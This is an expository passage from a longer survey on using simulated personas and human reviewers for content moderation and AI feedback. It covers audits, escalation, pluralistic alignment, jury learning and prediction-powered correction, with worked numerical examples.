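Models can all make the same mistake, so people need to check some of the comments a panel agrees on. In *OMIBench* (2026), a benchmark of olympiad problems, senior reviewers handled serious disagreements between human annotators and also rechecked a random 5% of the items each week without knowing who had worked on them. In one of its tasks, *Transect* (2026), a tool for evaluating AI agents, selects cases with low agreement plus a random 5%, but it sends them to another model, which may have the same blind spots.

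An audit is much better at measuring the error rate than at catching errors. Suppose a panel agrees on 10,000 comments a week and is wrong about 2% of them. Auditing 5% of the comments takes 500 reviews, which cost 250 on the scale above and find about ten of the 200 mistakes. That prevents little harm directly, but it estimates the error rate at 2%, give or take about 1.2 percentage points, and the ten mistakes may show what the panel tends to miss. Smaller audits give much less precise estimates. A check in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) suggested that automatic detectors had missed mistreatment in 13.8% of the sampled items, with a plausible range of 5.5% to 30.6%.

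For a few topics, a missed harm is so serious that a fixed rule is safer than any measure of uncertainty. If overlooking a threat were weighted at 100 instead of 5, and a review at 0.5, review would be worthwhile once the risk reached 0.5%. Five votes are too few to distinguish that risk from no risk at all, so it makes more sense to send every apparent threat of violence to a person, however confidently the panel agrees.

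Yu and colleagues ran into this difficulty when predicting days on which a river would be too warm for salmon. They set a penalty of 100 for missing such a day, 3 for a false alarm and 1 for a review, so reviewing a day that seemed safe was worthwhile if the risk of it being too warm was at least 1%. Their trained estimator of the model's errors ranked risky days better than a simple confidence rule did (an AUROC of 0.889 compared with 0.869), but it led to higher penalties (0.567 a day compared with 0.416) because there was too little data for it to estimate risks near 1% accurately.

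Fixed rules cover only topics that someone thought of in advance, and they can use up reviewers' time. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) simulates a platform with limited reviewers by ranking posts on their predicted hatefulness and engagement. Including engagement is sensible because a missed harmful post does more harm when it reaches more people, and persona divergence doesn't measure how many people will see it.

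### Who reviews the escalated comment

Escalating a disputed comment gives one person the final decision, so it matters who that person is. *DisaBench* (2026), which tests language models for harms to disabled people, had a fifth rater settle 143 disputed cases. The fifth rater labelled 57 harmful and 86 safe, which raised the overall rate of harm from 17.5% to 23.6%. Each of the four original raters gave the highest ratings to harms related to their own experience of disability, so a different fifth rater might well have produced a different rate.

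Chen and Lee (2026) studied this on a much larger scale in *Whose Judgments Count?*, with 16,221 US respondents who rated 102,463 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. With the comment and other traits held constant, women wanted to remove 33% of comments and men 30%. Asian respondents wanted to remove 39% and Black respondents 35%.

Chen and Lee then simulated moderation by drawing pools of 20 respondents. For each comment, one randomly chosen pool member who had rated it decided whether it stayed up. They measured how much this reduced the average toxicity of the remaining comments, as rated by each group. As the share of men in the pool rose from 10% to 90%, the reduction for women fell from 22.5% to 12%. With a pool that matched the US population, the reduction was 17.5% for women and 14.9% for men. With a pool that matched the gender, age and education of Reddit's moderators, it was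 12.1% for women and 15.0% for men.

A representative pool didn't protect everyone equally. In all four realistic pools that Chen and Lee tested, Black users had the smallest reduction of any racial group, at 10.6% to 13.5%. Black respondents were more likely than average to want comments removed, so the likely reason is that other moderators left up the comments that Black respondents found most toxic. Lesbian, gay and bisexual users were also less protected than others until they made up about 40% of the pool.

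Part of the effect may come from the design of the simulation. Each comment had only about five ratings, and the moderator's own toxicity rating seems to count towards their group's score. A woman who finds a comment toxic and removes it would then automatically lower the toxicity that women perceive. But the pattern also appeared when Chen and Lee used a model to estimate how respondents would judge comments they hadn't rated, so this overlap probably doesn't explain the whole effect. The respondents were not professional moderators applying a platform's rules, and the study doesn't measure the harm to people whose comments were wrongly removed.

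Giving each comment to several reviewers makes the outcome less random but reduces the influence of minority views. If one in six potential reviewers would remove a comment, a single random reviewer removes it 17% of the time, a majority of three 7% of the time, and a majority of five 4% of the time. In the simulation, when a majority of five decided, lesbian, gay and bisexual users had to make up about 70% of the reviewer pool, instead of 40%, to be as well protected as others. With three reviewers per comment, the same staff can also review only a third as many comments.

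Matching the reviewer to the group a comment targets is not a simple solution either, because Chance and colleagues found substantial disagreement about reclaimed slurs among members of the same community. Chen and Lee favour having platforms specify whose judgments a moderation system should follow, and in what proportions, instead of using a majority vote. A platform could apply the same principle to escalation by deciding in advance which reviewers handle which kinds of dispute.

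## Whether simulated feedback can replace feedback from a varied public

The more demanding use of a panel is to replace the public's feedback and put the personas' judgments directly into a model's training data or test scores.

Pluralistic feedback consists of judgments from people who differ, and the developer preserves those differences when using it. Whether personas can supply it depends on what the developer wants the differences for.

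### Three aims for varied feedback

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways a model can be pluralistic. An Overton pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers to a question. (In politics, the Overton window is the range of ideas the public finds acceptable.) A steerable model answers faithfully from whichever viewpoint the user chooses. A distributional model gives each answer as often as a particular population would.

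Suppose a user asks whether parents should read a teenager's private messages. Among parents, 60% say only if there is a specific worry, 30% say never and 10% say routinely. An Overton pluralistic model would describe all three positions in one reply. A steerable model would argue for "never" if the user asked for that view, and a distributional model would answer "never" 30% of the time. No model can respond in all three ways in the same reply.

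The Overton aim requires every reasonable view to appear on the panel, in any proportion. Personas have an advantage because a developer can write one for any known view, while a random sample of twenty parents has about a 12% chance of including nobody with the view that 10% of parents hold. The developer still has to find out which views exist and which are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues suggest surveying people for both, and warn that a badly chosen range can create false balance. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a single small model to give answers that cover the range of reasonable views, without separate models for different communities.

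Steering requires each persona to represent its viewpoint faithfully, so misportrayal and caricature matter most. Steering is easier with a philosophical position, which may imply only one answer to a question, than with a population whose members disagree.

Matching a distribution is the most demanding aim, because the panel needs the right views in the right proportions for a specific population. But 27 of the 63 persona studies that Batzner and colleagues reviewed aimed to represent an undifferentiated "general population". A perfect match also isn't always desirable, because the model would repeat a population's harmful opinions as often as people hold them.

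### Training on the preferences of personas

In ordinary preference training, raters see two answers to a request and choose the better one. The developer then trains a model to produce answers like the chosen ones. To replace the raters, the developer has simulated personas make the choices.

*PERSONA* (Castricato, Lile and colleagues, 2024) created 1,586 personas from US census records, adding personality traits and details written by GPT-4. GPT-4 answered a question without a persona, then rewrote the answer to suit one, and the persona was assumed to prefer the rewrite. The dataset contains 317,200 such pairs of answers, based on 3,868 questions. When GPT-4 played the persona and chose between the two answers, it picked the rewrite 96% of the time.

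Since GPT-4 wrote both answers and then judged them, the 96% mostly shows that it is consistent with itself. Castricato and colleagues also had 80 people imitate 20 of the personas, and GPT-4's agreement with them was mostly between 0.6 and 0.8 on Cohen's kappa. But these people worked from the same descriptions as GPT-4 and didn't have to belong to the groups described. Any stereotype they shared with GPT-4 would have raised the agreement.

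*Aligning Large Language Models via Fully Self-Synthetic Data* (2025) removes people from the process. A model generates requests for many personas, answers them, ranks its own answers and trains on the rankings. It ranks the answers by relevance and quality, so the variety may come mostly from what the personas ask about, and little from differences in what they value.

If personas disagree less than people do, a reward model trained on their choices will overstate how strongly people prefer the more popular answer. Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A to answer B, but 95% of personas do. A standard reward model gives each answer a score, and the difference between the scores is the logarithm of the odds of choosing A. That difference is ln(70/30) = 0.85 for people and ln(95/5) = 2.94 for personas, so the reward model learns a preference about three and a half times as strong as the real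 one. If the developer also uses these personas for testing, a model that always gives answer A will seem to suit 95% of the public when it suits 70%.

A more careful approach starts with what real people have said. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) used the answers of 100 respondents from each of 20 countries in an international values survey. Language models turned each person's answers into everyday requests, each with a reply that fits the person's values and one that doesn't, producing about 500,000 examples. Training a small Llama model on one country's examples moved it closer to that country's scores on a separate set of cultural dimensions, with an error up to 27.7% lower than strong alternatives. In a blind comparison, 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan found the trained models' replies more typical of their country's values.

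Agarwal and colleagues also checked whether the generated data kept the differences between people. Across five countries, a classifier could identify a respondent's country with 89.4% accuracy from the survey answers and 78.0% from the generated replies, compared with 20% by chance. Within countries, the pattern of distances between respondents changed by only about 5% of the average distance. This second result is less reassuring than it sounds, because survey answers and generated text have different units. The researchers therefore had to normalise the distances, and a uniform shrinking of all the differences between people would probably not show up. The human evaluators judged what was typical of their country, so their judgments are little evidence of how well the models serve people with less typical values.

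### Real users and their simulated twins

The most direct test of replacement had real and simulated users judge the same chatbots. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, brought back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbot replies two years earlier. Each person talked to four models without knowing which was which. One was an ordinary Llama model, and another received a description of the user in its prompt. The other two were trained further on the earlier ratings, one on everyone's ratings pooled together and the other with an adjustment for each user. GPT-4o then simulated each participant, using their demographics and what they had said about their values and how AI should behave. It talked to the four models itself and ranked them.

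The simulated users put the four models in the same overall order as the real users did, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.98, though a high correlation is easy to get with only four models. The simulation was much less accurate for individuals. It identified a person's favourite model in 32.3% of trials, compared with 25% by chance, and in 40.1% when given the person's real conversations. When people both rated and ranked the models in the same trial, the model they rated highest was also the one they ranked first 68.8% of the time.

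Poor individual predictions can still produce a good overall ranking, because many of the errors cancel out over 1,855 trials. Such a ranking is useful to a developer who wants to know which of several models most people prefer, but it doesn't show which users dislike the winner. The ranking wasn't fully reliable, because the simulation reversed the top two models when it used the real conversations. Simulated users also chose less varied topics than real users and were more influenced by where a model appeared on the screen.

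One of the human results makes it seem less important to predict each person's preferences accurately. After the first reply, people chose the model trained on pooled feedback in 28.5% of trials, compared with 22.0% for the ordinary Llama. Adjusting for each user raised this only to 31.8%, so most of the benefit came from the feedback of a varied group. But that feedback came from people, and the study doesn't test whether pooled feedback from personas would work as well.

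Showing a model someone's earlier judgments doesn't solve the problem either. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), this raised accuracy in predicting a particular evaluator's verdicts from 45.2% to 48.0% for harmlessness and from 49.6% to 51.0% for helpfulness. Random guessing would score 33.3%. These are averages over 64 set-ups, including poor ones, so a well-chosen set-up should do somewhat better.

### A good score that hides lost variety

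*The Persona Fidelity Gap*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, measures how much less varied personas are than a population of about 268,000 real Amazon reviewers. The researchers used the reviewers' data to build a mathematical space of preferences, in which people with similar tastes are close together. They then placed the personas in the same space based on their reactions to a range of test products.

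Basing personas on real users' histories, instead of creating them free-form, reduced one measure of the distance between the simulated and real populations about thirtyfold. Even so, only 4.6% to 9.4% of the real users had a persona nearby. Within a group, the personas' preferences had an average cosine similarity of 0.94 to 0.99, where 1 means that they point in exactly the same direction, compared with 0.56 to 0.68 for matched real users.

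Yet the personas ranked products correctly 72% to 85% of the time. Both results can be true. Suppose that in each of ten pairs of products, 80% of shoppers prefer the better-known one. If every persona always chooses the better-known product, the personas match 80% of real choices, but they all make the same choices. A developer who relied on their feedback would conclude that nobody wants the other ten products.

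The gap appeared with two open-weight models and four sets of products. Part of it could come from the measurement, because the personas' positions are based on their reactions to test products, while real users' positions are based on their reviews. Tastes in products may also differ from judgments about harm or offence. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat accuracy on individual items as evidence that a panel represents a varied public.

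### Predicting the votes of real raters

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) models individual real people. It uses the same large collection of toxicity ratings as Xu and colleagues, with five people's ratings for each comment. The model learns a numerical profile for each rater and each demographic group, then combines these with the text of a new comment to predict how each rater would score it.

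A developer specifies the composition of a jury, such as six women and six men. The software draws many 12-person juries that fit the specification, averages the predicted scores within each jury, and takes the median of those averages as the verdict. It also shows how often other juries of the same composition would have decided differently and finds the smallest change in composition that would reverse the verdict.

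On a scale from 0 to 4, the model's predictions for individual raters were off by 0.61 points on average. A model that made a single prediction per comment for all raters was off by 0.90, and a version that used each rater's groups but not their individual identity was off by 0.81. About two-thirds of the improvement over the single prediction therefore came from what the model had learned about individuals. For Black raters, the error fell from 1.12 with the single prediction to 0.65. When ten people rated the same comment, the model's estimate of their average was off by 0.27, compared with 0.41 for the single prediction.

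Gordon and colleagues also asked 18 online moderators to design juries. In the 16 usable responses, the share of non-White jurors was 2.9 times as high as in the original dataset. Using these juries changed the verdict on 14% of comments.

How the developer combines the jurors' judgments matters too. Suppose three people score answer A at 9, 9 and 2 out of 10, and all give answer B a 6. A has the higher average, but B is better for the person who is worst off. Sorensen and colleagues describe a family of formulas that range from maximising the average to protecting the person with the lowest score. The second approach is especially vulnerable to flattening. If a persona for the third person gives A an 8 instead of a 2, A wins under both rules and no one gets to consider that person's objection.

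Jury learning has a great advantage over personas because each simulated juror corresponds to a real person whose ratings the developer can check. But it needs ratings from thousands of people, and the software does not fill seats from groups with too few raters. It may also work less well for people unfamiliar to the model. When Xu and colleagues compared models on five datasets, jury learning was often among the best after their own model, but it did much worse on the toxicity ratings, where fewer of the raters were familiar to the model.

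Xu and colleagues also tried using personas to fill gaps in the data. They had a language model produce ratings for sparsely represented groups and mixed these with human ratings. The simulated ratings matched people's moderately well. The best way to mix them depended on the dataset, so a developer would need to set aside some human ratings to test whether the mixture helps.

### Correcting the personas with a human sample

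A developer who only needs an average can correct a panel's bias in the same way as that of digital twins, by having people judge a random sample of the items. The method is called prediction-powered inference:

corrected average = personas' average on all items + average of (human judgment − persona judgment) on the checked items

Suppose personas label 30% of a large collection of comments toxic. On a random sample of 200 of these comments, they label 28% toxic and people label 41% toxic. The personas are 13 points too low on the sample, so the corrected estimate for the collection is 30 + (41 − 28) = 43%.

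The same calculation can be written as 41 + (30 − 28). The 41% comes from the people, and the personas add only two points, because their ratings suggest that the sample is slightly less toxic than the whole collection.

As with digital twins, the personas make the estimate more precise only if they match people well on individual items. With the 200 human judgments alone, the margin of error is about ±6.8 points. If the personas missed 30 comments that people called toxic and wrongly flagged 4, using them would reduce the margin to about ±5.4 points. If they missed 46 and wrongly flagged 20, they would still flag 28% of the sample, but the margin would grow to about ±7.8 points. More advanced versions of the method avoid this by giving the personas less weight when they predict human judgments poorly.

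The correction adjusts the estimated share of toxic comments but doesn't fix individual verdicts. In the better of these two cases, the personas are still wrong about 34 of the 200 comments. The developer knows that they call too few comments toxic, but not which of the unchecked "not toxic" verdicts to change. The method is therefore well suited to estimating what share of a chatbot's replies a group finds offensive. It is much less useful for preference training, which requires knowing which of two particular replies people prefer.

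Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić extended the correction to several groups at once in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026). They estimated the average rating in each demographic group, using 1,000 human ratings of offensiveness and 1,000 of politeness from POPQUORN. The corrected methods could use 200 human ratings in each of 20 trials.

One version chose these ratings at random. The other started with a random batch, used it to identify which kinds of raters the model predicted worst, and collected more ratings from them. To keep this from distorting the result, it gave less weight to ratings that were more likely to be chosen. The table shows GPT-5.2's results for offensiveness, with errors in percentage points. The last column shows how often the margin of error contained the group's real average.

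| Method | Average error, all age groups | Error, age 50 and over | Margin contained the real average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 20.1 | 27.9 | 12% |
| Demographic persona | 19.7 | 28.4 | 13% |
| A few rated examples in the prompt | 14.2 | 24.5 | 53% |
| Correction with random human ratings | 3.9 | 5.6 | 95% |
| Correction with targeted human ratings | 6.0 | 5.2 | 95% |

Adding a persona hardly changed the error, while the human ratings removed most of it. Targeting the ratings reduced the error for the oldest group by only 0.4 points and increased the average error, so the simpler correction is better unless that group is the main concern. The main comparison doesn't include an estimate from the 200 human ratings alone, so it doesn't show how much GPT-5.2 contributed.

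The personas did much better on politeness. Their average error was 7.0 points, compared with 6.4 for the random correction and 7.1 for the targeted one. Uncorrected personas can therefore be good enough for some tasks, but a developer needs human ratings to find out which.

The correction also assumes that human ratings are true, which they may not be. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that some raters have no real opinion and others make one up on the spot. In two datasets of human feedback, removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. A developer should therefore repeat some questions to check raters' consistency before using their answers to correct anything.

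### Consent, participation and accountability

People replaced by simulated personas lose influence over the technology, however accurate the personas are. *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 16 papers and products that proposed or tested replacing human participants with models. The most common reason for replacing them was speed (14 of the 16), followed by lower cost and more diverse data (eight each) and protecting participants from harm (six).

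Agnew and colleagues argue that participation, as well as supplying data, should make developers respond to people's interests and give those people some power over the project. A participant can refuse a task, withdraw, complain, or tell a regulator or journalist about something unethical. Replacing the participant with a persona transfers that power to the developer. They find this especially troubling when developers simulate marginalised groups in the name of inclusion, because members of those groups still have no say.

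People can also change their minds, while what a model has learned about them largely stops changing when its training ends. Agnew and colleagues give the example of social media users' privacy concerns, which shifted after March 2018. A model trained on earlier text wouldn't predict the change. Some preferences are more stable. When Kirk and colleagues showed participants what they had written two years earlier about how AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their views. Yet 47% edited it when they had the chance, mostly in small ways.

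One reply is that much human feedback gives people little power anyway. A crowdworker who rates comments for a few cents each doesn't decide what the developer builds or how it uses the ratings. Agnew and colleagues also criticise participation that gives people no influence. If the realistic alternative to simulation is this kind of feedback, replacing it loses less than their ideal of participation suggests. But raters' lack of power is at least as good a reason to give them more influence as to stop asking them.

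The case for simulated feedback is stronger for groups that are hard to recruit, because the alternative may be no estimate at all. But models often do worst on these groups, and Amin and colleagues accept that people remain indispensable there.

A group's previous answers can make its simulated feedback more accurate. In *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026), personas built from answers to 80% of the questions in the General Social Survey gave the most accurate results for groups of every size, and their advantage was greatest for small groups. Personas built from a different survey did worst. A developer could therefore interview a small group once and reuse the answers for closely related questions, instead of recruiting its members every time.

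The group should have a say in that reuse. Agnew and colleagues accept that some communities may want to give up their role in development, but think developers should ask them first. They also suggest that participants help set a project's goals and monitor whether the substitutes represent their concerns. In practice, members could review a sample of the personas' verdicts, correct them, and withdraw permission if the developer ignored the corrections.

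Another serious reason to use personas is to protect people from harm, since rating abusive content can be distressing. Agnew and colleagues accept that a researcher might consider this protection worth some loss of accuracy. Collecting more human ratings where models do worst can instead give more work to groups that are already marginalised, as Mehrotra and colleagues warn. They recommend telling participants about this and paying them accordingly.

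Early testing is the least controversial use. Personas can help a developer find a confusing question or reject a clearly worse chatbot before asking people to spend an hour on it. The simulated users in the study by Kirk and colleagues were accurate enough for this screening, but not for choosing reliably between the two best models. People will never see the answers that screening removes, even if a minority would have preferred them. A developer can guard against this by including a few randomly chosen rejected answers in the human test.
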